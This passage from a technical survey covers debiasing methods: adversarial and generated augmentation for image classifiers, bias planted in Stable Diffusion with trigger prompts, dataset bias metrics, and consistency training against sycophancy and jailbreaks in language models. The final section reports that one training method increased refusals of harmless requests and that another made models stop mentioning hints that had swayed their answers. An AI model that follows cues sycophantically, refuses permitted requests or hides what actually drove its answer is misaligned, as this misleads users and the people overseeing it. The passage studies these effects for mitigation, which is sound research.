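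Lim and colleagues added BiasAdv to ordinary training and to Learning from Failure. When 0.5% of the images in Corrupted CIFAR-10 were conflicting, it raised accuracy from 21.3% to 28.4% with ordinary training and from 28.8% to 36.8% with Learning from Failure. On conflicting faces in BFFHQ, it raised accuracy from 54.1% to 57.7% with ordinary training and from 63.0% to 72.4% with Learning from Failure. Average accuracy on BFFHQ with Learning from Failure also rose, to 82.0%, so BiasAdv recovered some of the accuracy that reweighting had lost on aligned faces.

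The results were less clear on MetaShift, the photographs of cats indoors and dogs outdoors. With 1% conflicting images, accuracy in the worst group rose from 51.9% to 53.9% with ordinary training and from 52.8% to 53.5% with Learning from Failure. Each figure is an average of three runs, with standard deviations of two to four points, so these gains could be due to chance.

Lim and colleagues also checked which part of the method matters, again on conflicting faces:

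| Images added to Learning from Failure | Accuracy on conflicting faces |
|---|---|
| none | 63.0% |
| with random noise | 64.3% |
| from an attack on the main network | 60.8% |
| from an attack on the auxiliary network, $\lambda=0$ | 66.1% |
| from the full method | 72.4% |

The usual form of adversarial training, which attacks the main network, made the bias slightly worse here. Most of the gain depends on the term that protects the main network's prediction. Heat maps of the image regions behind the decision highlighted areas such as the forehead when this term was included, but often highlighted the background when it was left out. A network trained in the ordinary way had relied on beards and moustaches.

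The trained network also did better on test images with eight kinds of damage absent from training, such as blur and missing pixels. Accuracy on conflicting faces was 8 to 14 points higher than with Learning from Failure alone. The cue was still gender, so this didn't test the network on a held-out bias.

Adversarial noise can let a network tell constructed samples from natural ones, and BiasAdv even normalizes the altered images separately inside the main network. In principle, the network could learn to ignore the cue only when the noise is present. The gains on unaltered test images show that this did not happen completely, but it may partly explain why a large gap remains.

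Lim and colleagues also chose the method's settings by experiment, and their published comparison of settings uses accuracy on conflicting faces. A developer with only the biased data would have very few such images for comparing settings.

### Attacks that use labels for the cue

Zhang and Sang used attacks to balance training data three years before BiasAdv, but their method requires a cue label for each image. They attack a classifier that predicts the cue while trying to preserve the prediction for the main task. In their version of the digit experiment, digits 0 to 4 always had a red background in training and digits 5 to 9 always had a brown one. Ordinary training reached 55.6% on the balanced test.

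Generating the altered images once, before training, brought accuracy only to 64.5%. The main network gradually learned to ignore the alterations, so the new images became effectively copies of the old ones. Zhang and Sang therefore made the cue classifier share the main network's features and repeated the attack throughout training, which raised accuracy to 80.6%. Training the cue classifier to resist attacks raised accuracy further, to 91.8%.

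They also tried the method on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, where nobody had planted the bias. The network had to recognize attributes such as arched eyebrows, which in this dataset are more than 15 times as common among women as among men. Balanced accuracy rose only from 73.6% to 74.3%. The average gap between women and men in how often the network recognized attributes correctly fell from about 16 to 10 percentage points, a reduction of 40%, compared with 93% for the equivalent measure on the digits. Discarding photographs from the larger group cut the gap to 7 points but lowered accuracy to 66.4%.

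Shukla, Srikanth and colleagues (2024), in *Utilizing Adversarial Examples for Bias Mitigation and Accuracy Enhancement*, treat such images as counterfactuals, meaning versions of a photograph in which only the sensitive attribute differs. They object to making counterfactuals with an image generator because the generator has its own biases. When StyleGAN2, a widely used generator, turned men into women, it also gave them darker lipstick and bigger smiles. Training a smile detector on those pictures could strengthen the detector's association between women and smiling.

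Their alternative is to alter photographs to fool a gender classifier, sort the altered photographs by how hard they are for the smile detector, and fine-tune the detector on them together with the originals. On CelebA, the gap in error rates between women and men fell from 0.088 to 0.050, while accuracy rose from 84.3% to 91.9%. The main comparison doesn't include a detector fine-tuned for equally long on unaltered photographs, so part of this improvement may come from the extra training.

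The method did not work for every attribute. For "big nose", the gap grew from 0.332 to 0.354. For "wavy hair", which Shukla and colleagues count as a success, the gap fell only from 0.347 to 0.340, and a related measure computed only on people with wavy hair got worse.

### Generated and translated images

In 2022, An, Kim and colleagues tested in *A2* whether it matters which images are augmented. They added cropped and rotated copies to a version of Colored MNIST in which 99.5% of images were aligned. Copies of conflicting images raised accuracy on conflicting digits from 33.4% to 37.1%, while copies of aligned images lowered it to 24.9%. Indiscriminate augmentation can therefore make a bias worse, as one would expect if the added copies strengthen the colour cue.

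The method trains a biased classifier, picks out the few images with the highest loss, and adapts StyleGAN2 to produce images like them. The adapted generator then translates each bias-aligned image into a bias-conflicting one with the same label. Accuracy on conflicting digits rose to 67.5%. On the distorted objects it rose only from 13.2% to 16.0%, because the generator sometimes applied every kind of distortion at once and made the object hard to recognize. In photographs of racing, the generator turned a single car into several. On BFFHQ, only 60% of the images picked out as conflicting were conflicting.

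More recent work mostly uses diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step. *DiffInject* (2024) uses one to transfer the style of high-loss images to others and adds the results to the training data, though some of its images contain visible artifacts. *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification* (2025) fine-tunes a diffusion model on each group of training images and generates the same number of images for every group. It reports better results than an earlier method that used generated images without this fine-tuning. *Model Debiasing by Learnable Data Augmentation* (2024) blends biased with unbiased images instead of using a generator, and learns the proportions with an adversary.

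*Diffusing DeBias* uses a diffusion model to generate biased images for training an auxiliary model. The auxiliary model then either supplies the weights for Learning from Failure or marks the real images it gets badly wrong as bias-conflicting, so that Group DRO can use these labels to train the main model. In both cases, the main model trains only on real images.

The method worked well on Waterbirds, where the cue is a land or water background. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 62.6% to 91.6%, about the same as Group DRO with true labels for the cue. The method did not reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10 without a planted bias. Training the diffusion model takes considerable time, about 14 hours for BFFHQ even with images of only 64 by 64 pixels.

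BFFHQ allows a rough comparison over time, using accuracy on conflicting faces:

| Study | Ordinary training | Learning from Failure | Best new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues | 50.8% | 55.7% | 56.7% |
| Lim and colleagues | 54.1% | 63.0% | 72.4% |
| *Diffusing DeBias* | 60.1% | 63.0% | 74.7% |

The result of ordinary training differs by nine points between studies, and An and colleagues also report 43.9% elsewhere in their paper. Differences in set-up can therefore be as large as the reported gains. *Diffusing DeBias* leaves BiasAdv out of its comparison. Its result is 2.3 points higher than BiasAdv's, but that gap is about as large as the standard deviation of its own result, so it is unclear whether two years of work brought any progress on this dataset.

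### Counterexamples that a teacher checks

Counterfactual knowledge distillation is the recent method closest to BiasAdv, but it makes visible edits. A diffusion model changes each training image as little as possible until the biased classifier changes its prediction. A teacher, in practice a human expert, then checks the result. If the classifier now predicts a smile only because a watermark has become stronger, the teacher says that the person still isn't smiling, and the developers add the image to the training data with its original label. If the mouth itself has changed, they discard the image. The teacher serves the same purpose as the $\lambda$ term in BiasAdv, which guards against changes to the feature that matters.

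*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) reports that training on generated counterexamples works even when the original training data contain no images in which the cue conflicts with the label. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to unrelated signals.) The paper argues that its method was at a disadvantage because the competing methods received perfect labels for the cue. But its method had a teacher, which is also a valuable source of information, and the competing methods did not. The teacher is a human expert, though an unbiased model can take that role in large experiments. A developer who already had an unbiased model would have little need to repair another one.

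The method also helped when there was no planted correlation. The paper attributes this to the removal of other, unknown cues, but the classifier may instead have learned the task better from a good teacher.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared the method with four others under harder conditions, with little data and very strong correlations. The method was the most consistent of the five at improving performance on data without the planted correlation. Bender co-invented it, so the test is not fully independent.

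Delzer and Bender also kept the planted correlation in the validation data, which developers use to choose settings. In many earlier evaluations, the validation data included plenty of images that conflicted with the correlation. With only a few such images, the choice of settings became unreliable for all the methods, and automatic labelling of the cue often failed too. This suggests that the published gains of methods like BiasAdv are somewhat larger than a developer without balanced data should expect.

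Work in 2026 has turned to the generators. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026) describes the speed of generation and the quality of the counterfactuals as the bottleneck for counterfactual knowledge distillation. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) addresses only one known cue, the background, which is easier to edit cleanly.

*Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction* (2026) tries to remove the bias from a diffusion model before anyone trains on its output, which would answer the objection of Shukla and colleagues. One of its tests used online comments instead of images. For comments that mention Black people, the classifier's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 76.2% and its false positives fell. For comments that mention men, accuracy fell from 87.8% to 87.2%. The paper did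 not compare these results with those from training on an uncorrected diffusion model's data, so the results don't show whether the correction itself helped.

### Planted bias in image generators

Cai, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDebias*, plant biases in Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. They fine-tune it so that a prompt containing both "president" and "writing", for instance, produces a bald man with a red tie. The training captions never mention the baldness or the tie. To ensure that neither word has this effect alone, they add twice as many normal images, each captioned with only one of the two words. They build 17 such models, with planted attributes ranging from race and age to cowboy hats and Nike T-shirts.

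A model that can answer questions about pictures looks for the bias in a few of the generator's outputs. It lists attributes that appear suspiciously often, along with possible alternatives, such as a surgical cap if doctors always wear bandanas. In the repair step, the generator produces images from the trigger prompts, and CLIP, a model that measures how well an image fits a text, scores them. Training lowers the score for the planted attribute and raises it for the alternatives. Between these steps, the generator trains on ordinary captioned images to preserve its quality.

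The repair is adversarial training in a loose sense, because it uses prompts on which the current model fails. BiasAdv trains on constructed biased samples, whereas the repair gets its training signal from CLIP's scores of the generator's own output and uses no constructed correct image for the trigger prompt.

Three vision-language models served as judges. The average share of images with the planted attribute fell from 88.4% to 11.8% by the first judge's ratings, from 86.4% to 15.7% by the second's, and from 90.1% to 20.4% by the third's. Cai and colleagues call the remaining bias negligible, which is hard to accept when the rate is still one in five by one judge's ratings. Ratings also varied widely between judges. For race, the rates after repair were 6.7%, 20.0% and 43.3%. For a competing method, also on race, the rates were at least 95% with two judges and 1.7% with the third.

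The measure also covers only how often the planted attribute appears. For gender, the rate fell from 85–91% to 8–10%. If the planted attribute was one gender, almost all of the repaired model's images may now show the other, which would still count as a success under this measure.

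## How planted bias differs from bias in real datasets

In Colored MNIST, every image contains a coloured digit, and its colour predicts which digit it is. Few ordinary datasets are this regular. A skateboard in a photograph suggests that the person is a man, but most photographs contain no skateboard, and its absence reveals almost nothing about the person's sex. *Towards Real World Debiasing* (Wang, Kuang and colleagues, 2024; later retitled *Rethinking Debiasing*) measured this difference, then tested whether debiasing methods still work when most examples lack a strong cue.

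### Magnitude and prevalence

The measurement treats each value of a cue separately, so a water background gets its own score. The magnitude of a value $a$ is the distance between the distribution of labels $y$ in the whole dataset and their distribution among examples with that value:

$$\rho_a=\mathrm{KL}\big(P(y)\,\|\,P(y\mid a)\big)=\sum_y P(y)\ln\frac{P(y)}{P(y\mid a)}$$

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is zero if the value leaves the distribution of labels unchanged. The prevalence is the share of examples with a value whose magnitude exceeds a threshold $\theta$:

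$$\text{Prv}=\sum_{a:\,\rho_a>\theta}P(a)$$

For a small example, take two datasets of photographs, each half boats and half cars.

| Dataset | Background | Share of photographs | Share of these that show boats | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | water | 50% | 95% | 0.83 |
| Planted | road | 50% | 5% | 0.83 |
| Less regular | water | 10% | 90% | 0.51 |
| Less regular | anything else | 90% | 46% | 0.004 |

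With a threshold of 0.1, both backgrounds count as biased in the planted dataset, so its prevalence is 1. In the other dataset only water counts, and the prevalence is 0.1. Wang, Kuang and colleagues call the remaining 90% of its photographs bias-neutral samples. The usual division into bias-aligned and bias-conflicting samples has no neutral category, so a boat on a lawn would count as conflicting, although the lawn barely helps to predict the label.

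Nam and colleagues define a biased dataset using conditional entropy, which can fail to reflect a strong cue. If 90% of all photographs show boats but only 10% of those taken on a road do, knowing that a photograph was taken on a road changes the best guess from boat to no boat. The label's entropy is the same with or without that knowledge, so comparing entropies would show no effect.

The main comparison uses two real datasets. COCO is a large collection of internet photographs, and the pair of attributes is gender and skateboards. COMPAS contains a commercial algorithm's estimates of how likely convicted people are to reoffend, and the pair is race and risk level. At a threshold of 0.1, the prevalence is 0.08 in COCO and 0.15 in COMPAS, compared with 1 in the standard benchmarks.

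COMPAS gives a reason not to equate low prevalence with little harm. The dataset is known for its bias against Black defendants, who make up roughly half of the people in it. If their group were above the threshold, the prevalence would be at least about 0.5. It is lower, so this bias must fall below the threshold.

A sample is neutral only with respect to the cue that someone measured. A photograph without a skateboard may still have a background from which a model can guess the answer.

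### Why high prevalence requires an even split

The shifts caused by the different values of a cue have to balance out over the whole dataset. With two classes and two cue values, suppose that the first value occurs in a share $p$ of the examples and raises the probability of its class by $\rho_+$. The second value then raises the probability of the other class by

$$\rho_-=\frac{p}{1-p}\,\rho_+$$

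In the less regular boat dataset, water occurs in 10% of the photographs and raises the probability of a boat by 40 percentage points, so the other backgrounds can raise the probability of a car by only 4.4 points. These figures are differences in probability, which Wang, Kuang and colleagues use in the proofs instead of the KL divergence.

Both values can be strongly biased only if each is about as common as the class it points to. By the first proposition, the value's share of the examples and the class's share become equal as the threshold for calling a value biased approaches its maximum. At lower thresholds, the two shares can differ much more. With evenly split classes and the comparison's threshold of 0.1, a cue value can occur in 30% to 70% of the examples and the prevalence can still be 1.

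The second proposition covers cues and classes that are equally rare. Suppose that 5% of photographs show boats, 5% show water, and 90.5% of those with water show boats. The magnitude for water is 2.04. Of the photographs without water, 99.5% show no boat, but that is true of 95% of all photographs, so the magnitude for "no water" is only 0.07. Only water exceeds a threshold of 0.1, so the prevalence at that threshold is 0.05. As boats and water become rarer still, the magnitude for "no water" approaches zero.

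So skewed data tend to have low prevalence, but the propositions don't show how often real data are skewed. Plots of two more real datasets, on income and credit, also look unlike the benchmarks. CelebA looks like the benchmarks when heavy makeup is the label and gender is the cue, although nobody planted that correlation.

### What happens to methods with an auxiliary biased model

Wang, Kuang and colleagues built versions of Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10 with different distributions of bias. In the usual version, each of ten colours predicts its digit 98% of the time. In the second, only one colour does so. In the third, all ten colours predict their digits, but only half of the time. They also trained on digits without any planted bias. Average accuracy on a balanced test set was as follows:

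| Training on the digits | Ten colours, 98% | One colour, 98% | Ten colours, 50% | No planted bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 53.4% | 89.8% | 91.7% | 94.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 64.6% | 63.3% | 69.7% | 70.2% |
| Learning from Failure with the fix | 68.0% | 89.1% | 91.2% | 93.2% |

Learning from Failure helped only in the first column. In the others, it lowered accuracy by more than 20 points. It did not help even on the conflicting digits, where accuracy with one biased colour fell from 85.2% to 58.0%. Three related methods also lowered accuracy on these versions of the digits. On the second and third versions of the distorted objects, all four methods scored between 54% and 57%, while ordinary training scored 64% to 65%.

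The weights in Learning from Failure single out conflicting images only if the biased network learns nothing but the cue. When most images are neutral, however, colour helps little in classifying them, so the biased network learns the shapes of the digits. Its loss on neutral images becomes low, and they get little weight in the main network's training, even though they are the most useful for learning the task. The weights recorded during training on the one-colour data are consistent with this explanation.

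Neutral images can't fully explain the drop in accuracy, because accuracy still falls by 22 points in the ten-colour, 50% version, where Wang, Kuang and colleagues class every image as aligned or conflicting. To study neutral images under weak bias, they had to build another version with only five biased colours. A more general description fits all three columns. Whenever the cue is not by far the easiest thing to learn, the auxiliary model learns part of the task, and the method then neglects whatever that model has learned.

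Whether these versions count as "low prevalence" also depends on the threshold. By the formula above, a colour that predicts its digit half the time has a magnitude of 0.37. In the one-colour version, the other nine colours have a magnitude of about 0.29 if all colours are equally common, because almost none of the images in those colours show the digit tied to the biased colour. Both versions would therefore have a prevalence of 1 at the threshold of 0.1 used for COCO and COMPAS. They are easier to defend as examples of weaker or less regular bias than as copies of those two datasets.

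*Delving into Identify-Emphasize Paradigm for Combating Unknown Bias* (2023) reports that when Colored MNIST has no planted bias, its method tends to misidentify hard images as bias-conflicting. The method's accuracy dropped slightly as a result but stayed above that of Learning from Failure. Applying such a method is therefore risky when a developer doesn't know whether a dataset is biased.

### Destroying the task feature

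The fix, called Debias in Destruction, changes only the auxiliary model's training data. For images, Wang, Kuang and colleagues cut each picture into square patches and shuffle them. In digit images, this removes the digit's shape but keeps its colour, so the auxiliary model has little to learn from except the cue. For text, they shuffle the words in each sentence. For the hair colour recognition task on CelebA, they convert the auxiliary model's photographs to greyscale.

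To construct the biased examples, a developer needs to know which feature matters for the task and how to destroy it without destroying the cue, but doesn't need to know what the cue is. Destroying only the feature would be difficult if it and the cue were both shapes, as with age and gender in faces. The result also depends heavily on patch size. On distorted objects with one biased distortion, patches of 8 pixels raised the average accuracy of Learning from Failure from 54.2% to 63.1%. With patches of 2, 4 or 16 pixels, accuracy stayed between 53.7% and 55.4%.

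On data with weaker bias, the fix mostly restores the accuracy that Learning from Failure had lost. Average accuracy in the table is still slightly below that of ordinary training in every column but the first. The fix helps most clearly on conflicting digits in the one-colour version, where accuracy reached 90.5%, five points above ordinary training. On the objects, ordinary training still worked best for both weaker forms of bias.

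The fix can also overcorrect. When Wang, Kuang and colleagues combined it with one of the other methods on the one-colour digits, accuracy was 89.3% on conflicting images but only 32.0% on aligned ones. The model had apparently learned to reject the digit associated with each colour.

The tests on less artificial data used Just Train Twice, which trains a first model, finds the examples it gets wrong, and gives them extra weight when training a second. Accuracy in the worst group was as follows:

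| Dataset | Ordinary training | Just Train Twice | With the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (hair colour) | 45.6% | 73.1% | 81.6% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 50.9% | 59.5% | 65.9% |
| MultiNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 76.4% | 73.0% | 75.7% |

The original method already helped a lot on two of the three datasets. This weakens, at least for this method, the paper's conclusion that existing methods can't handle real-world bias. The gain on CelebA came with a drop in average accuracy from 95.8% to 80.5%, and the fix recovered only part of that drop.

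### Whether the criticism applies to BiasAdv

Wang, Kuang and colleagues list BiasAdv among the methods that rely on an auxiliary biased model, but they did not test it. Extending the criticism to BiasAdv is therefore an inference, and part of the criticism may not apply. When combined with Learning from Failure, BiasAdv would still use altered versions of neutral images. With ordinary training, it doesn't reduce the weight of any original image.

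The other part of the criticism applies more directly. If the auxiliary model has learned the object's shape, attacking it may alter the shape and leave the cue unchanged. The term that protects the main model's prediction should limit this damage, but it can't make the attack change the cue. On mostly neutral data, BiasAdv would therefore probably lose much of its benefit but do less harm than Learning from Failure.

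### What statistics of a dataset leave out

Other work also suggests that success on one benchmark is a poor guide to success on others. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared published results for 22 methods. The best method on Waterbirds was the second-worst on NICO++, another image benchmark. *Bias Begins with Data* (2025) found similarly unstable rankings of debiasing methods across fairness datasets. The rankings depended partly on how well a dataset's other features predicted the sensitive attribute.

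Bell and colleagues argue that three things determine how much trouble a cue causes: how often it occurs with the label, how easily the model can learn it, and how easily the model can learn the task. Magnitude and prevalence describe only the first. For example, a model that takes only greyscale input can't use the colours in Colored MNIST, however well they predict the digits.

Their own measure, $K$, therefore depends on the model. They train one model normally and another with extra weight on small groups, then compare how well the two predict the labels in the worst group:

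$$K=\log\frac{P(\text{labels in the worst group}\mid\text{reweighted model})}{P(\text{labels in the worst group}\mid\text{ordinary model})}$$

A high $K$ means that reliance on the cue accounts for much of the difficulty. $K$ was 2.39 for CelebA and 1.32 for Waterbirds, but only 0.18 for MetaShift, the cat and dog photographs on which BiasAdv produced no clear gain. A low $K$ would fit that result, though Lim and colleagues may have used a differently biased selection of the photographs.

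$K$ was also low for Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects from around the world. Image classifiers do worse on objects from non-Western regions. This disparity is important, but the low $K$ suggests that it is mostly not caused by a misleading cue. If so, training on examples with an altered cue would be the wrong remedy.

Real data can also contain several cues at once. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues, 2026) studied UrbanCars, where both the background and a second object correlate with the type of car. Instead of training on constructed examples, the methods it tested leave a pretrained model unchanged and remove the cue from its output features. A simple classifier on the untreated features reached 38.7% accuracy in the worst group. With one recent method, PRISM, this fell to 3.2%, and naming both cues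 correctly raised it only to 17.7%. Mertia and colleagues think that the two cues overlap in the model's features, so removing one leaves traces of the other. The cues in UrbanCars are planted too, but the result shows that testing a method on a single cue can reveal little about how it will perform on data with two.

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) argues from theory that Colored MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds favour existing methods because each has simple cues whose link to the label changes sharply between groups. Subtler changes spread over many features can weaken the conditions that make bias removal feasible.

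Some real bias is strong, however. Delzer and Bender consider the very strong correlations in their tests realistic for medicine. They cite a pneumonia detector that relied on markings specific to each hospital. If hospitals differ greatly in the share of their patients who have pneumonia, such data could closely resemble a benchmark with planted bias.

Rare cues can also be harmful. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) reports that networks that had learned a rare cue still relied on it about as much after further training without the examples that contained it. This held on all three datasets.

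Measuring the bias in a dataset can show whether a benchmark resembles a developer's data, and how much a model could gain from using a known cue in that data. It can't show whether the model uses the cue. Models pick up the bias in COMPAS, for example, even though its measured magnitude is very low. The measurement also requires labels for the cue and access to the training data, which companies often don't publish for deployed models. Finding bias in those models requires testing their outputs, as in hiring audits that change only the name on an application.

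## Training language models to ignore hints in a question

A developer can test whether a hint affects a language model by asking the same multiple-choice question with and without an added line such as "90% of people choose B". The prompts are otherwise identical, so if the model picks B much more often with the line, the line is the cause. The test doesn't require access to the model's training data, and the pairs of prompts can also be used as training examples.

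Studies measure changed answers in different ways. Chua and colleagues use the biased reasoning rate, the share of questions on which the model picks a particular wrong option with the hint minus the share on which it picks that option without the hint. A model that picks that option 30% of the time with the hint and 10% without it has a rate of 20%. Wang, Zhao and colleagues use the robustness rate, the share of questions on which the answer stays the same. This rate also falls when an answer changes by chance or moves away from the hint, so a low value doesn't always mean the model follows hints.

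### Bias-augmented consistency training

Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer questions containing a hint the same way it had answered them without the hint. They used 10,000 training pairs and added 10,000 ordinary instructions so that the model would not forget how to follow them. The only type of hint in training was a user suggesting an answer. GPT-4 wrote 64 paraphrases of this suggestion, which appeared at different places in the prompt.

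They then tested the model on new question sets, using the trained cue and eight others. A control model had the same amount of extra training on its own answers, but to questions without hints. The table gives the biased reasoning rate for all cues except "Are you sure?" and answer order, where it gives the share of answers that changed.

| Cue | Original | Control | Trained on hints |
|---|---|---|---|
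| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| Worked example in the prompt with a wrong label | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| Black square beside the correct option in the examples, then beside a wrong one | 52% | 34% | 21% |
| Irrelevant fact about one option | 14% | 12% | 6% |
| Examples in which good bets always happened to win | 34% | 33% | 25% |
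| Wrong answer inserted as the model's own | 33% | 32% | 25% |
| Argument for a wrong option | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Order of two answers to compare | 51% | 48% | 49% |

On the trained cue, the rate fell by 86%. On the held-out cues, it fell from 43% to 27% on average, a reduction of 37%. The control model's rate fell to 38%, so about a third of the improvement on held-out cues may come from the extra training and have nothing to do with hints. Varying the wording of the suggestion also helped, since the average reduction on held-out cues was only 20% with a single version.

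The method did little to reduce the influence of arguments for a wrong option, perhaps because the model copies the flawed steps instead of just choosing the suggested letter. It had no effect on bias from the order of answers. Order involves no text that the model could learn to ignore, and the usual training pair is impossible because two answers must always appear in some order.

The model also did not become more consistent in general. When GPT-4 reworded the questions without changing their meaning, the model's answers varied slightly more than before training, as did the control model's.

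The side effects were small. Accuracy on plain questions fell from 62.9% to 61.5%, but the control model scored 61.1%, so the hints probably did not cause the drop. On tasks that require a model to repeat a user's mistake exactly, accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0%. The model may be ignoring more of the user's text than it should.

### Matching internal activations

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared this method with one that acts inside the model. As a language model reads a prompt, each of its layers represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations. Activation consistency training makes the activations for the prompt with a hint resemble those for the plain prompt. Its loss is

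$$\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\Big[\big\lVert h_{\theta,t,l}(\text{with hint})-h_{\theta_0,t,l}(\text{plain})\big\rVert^2\Big]$$

where $h$ stands for the activations at position $t$ in the text and layer $l$, $\theta$ for the parameters in training and $\theta_0$ for the original ones. The average covers only the text that both prompts share at the end, because training became unstable when it covered every position.

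A preliminary test suggested that this could work. When Irpan and colleagues copied the plain prompt's activations into Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, while it read the prompt with the hint, the model avoided the suggested wrong answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% normally. Training recovered only part of this gain. The table shows how often each model avoided a wrong answer that the user had suggested:

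| Model | Original | Bias-augmented training | Activation matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

Irpan and colleagues conclude that the methods work equally well against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, but their results support this only for the four Gemma models. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, activation matching improved resistance to sycophancy by 0.7 points, which is within the margin of error, and lowered accuracy on plain questions from 90.3% to 87.8%. Bias-augmented training improved resistance by 3.2 points and lowered accuracy by 1.2 points.

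The methods differed more on jailbreaks, which are prompts that wrap a harmful request in text meant to get past a model's refusal. The wrapping is the cue to ignore, and the training target is the model's refusal of the bare request. On one set of attacks against Gemini 2.5 Flash, bias-augmented training cut the success rate from 67.8% to 2.9%, while activation matching cut it only to 52.2%. But bias-augmented training also made the model refuse more harmless requests that look harmful. On one test of such requests, the share the model answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1% after bias-augmented training and to 95.2% after activation matching.

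The source of the target answers also matters. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers that GPT-3.5 had produced for Chua and colleagues, its accuracy on plain questions dropped from 90.3% to 66.4%, apparently because the answers came from a weaker model. Training a model on its own answers avoids this problem, but a model that behaves badly on plain prompts would learn to behave badly on prompts with hints too.

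### Training on the model's current answers

In bias-augmented training, the targets come from the model as it was before training. The model learns to imitate these texts and never gets feedback on what it would now write itself. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, therefore let the model answer the question with the hint at every step of training, while a frozen copy of the original model rates the answer. The copy sees only the plain question. For each token $y_t$ (a word or part of a word) in the answer, they calculate

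$$\delta_t=\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t},\,\text{with hint})-\log\pi_T(y_t\mid y_{<t},\,\text{plain})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training gives the token and $\pi_T$ the probability that the copy gives it. If the letter A has a probability of 60% with the hint and 10% without it, $\delta_t$ is $\ln 6\approx1.8$, and training makes that letter less likely. If the two probabilities are equal, $\delta_t$ is zero and the token needs no correction.

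They tried this on three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. On average, the models gave the suggested wrong answer on 15.4% of questions before the training and 8.1% after it, compared with 11.2% after ordinary bias-augmented training. Some of these answers are mistakes the models would have made anyway. The biased reasoning rate, which excludes those mistakes, fell to between 1% and 3%, about half the rate after bias-augmented training.

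In a test question about which of four factors raises the risk of lung cancer, the hint attributed the answer "saturated fat" to a leading expert. After bias-augmented training, Qwen3-8B cited a trial that pointed to high-dose beta-carotene supplements and identified this as the right answer, but still answered "saturated fat". The version trained on its own current answers cited the same trial and chose the supplements.

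The two methods differed more in their side effects. Bias-augmented training against sycophancy lowered gpt-oss-20b's scores on tests of science, mathematics and instruction following by 15 to 35 points. With on-policy training, the new method, the model stayed within about 7 points of its original scores. However, the bias-augmented training that Han and colleagues describe uses only questions with hints, whereas Chua and colleagues mixed in ordinary instructions and saw almost no damage. This difference may explain part of the drop. On-policy training is slower, taking about 48 hours for the three models, compared with 2.5 hours for bias-augmented training.

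Every hint in these experiments pointed to a wrong answer, in both training and testing, so a good sycophancy score could mean either that the model answers independently or that it has learned to reject suggestions. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested four consistency methods, including bias-augmented training and activation matching, in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. They found that correct hints lost about as much influence as wrong ones, and that the training's effect usually faded when the hint moved. Han and colleagues also tested only new wordings of the trained hint, so their sycophancy results give no evidence about kinds of hint left out of training.

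Matching a whole response can also train a model not to mention the hint, because the target never mentions it. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, found that bias-augmented training made models less likely to mention the hint even when it had changed their answer, which makes the remaining bias harder to notice.

Their alternative matches only how often the model gives the suggested answer. Suppose that it does so in 40% of its responses with the hint and 5% without it. Each response with the hint then earns

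$$r=-(0.40-0.05)\,(T-0.40)$$

where $T$ is 1 if the response gives the suggested answer and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is −0.21 in the first case and +0.14 in the second. As the two rates approach each other, both rewards shrink to zero. The model is free to mention the hint, since only the final answer counts.

Imran and colleagues used bias-augmented training and rate matching to train two models, with arguments for a wrong option as the cue, and tested them on five other cues. On Llama 3.1 8B, the two methods reduced the influence of these other cues equally. On gpt-oss-20b, only rate matching reduced it on average, mainly because bias-augmented training made the model more likely to defend a wrong answer inserted as if it were the model's own. Rate matching needed only 64 questions, but the model had to write 128 responses to each version of every question, more than 16,000 in all.

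### Epistemic Independence Training

The methods so far train a model to behave as it would without the hint, so they can't improve on the answers it already gives without one. Epistemic Independence Training (Wang, Zhao and colleagues) also uses the correct answers. The hint is right in half of the training questions, so that it doesn't predict the answer.

Researchers trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on 4,637 questions about mathematics, physics, law and chemistry. Each question had two options and a line about what most people believe, built from one of 24 templates. The model wrote eight responses to each question, and training made responses with above-average rewards more likely. The test used 432 questions about biology, computer science, economics and health.

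The rewards were as follows, with a further 0.1 point for a response in the required format:

| | Hint is right | Hint is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers correctly | 1 | 1.5 |
| Model answers incorrectly | −0.3 | −0.5 |

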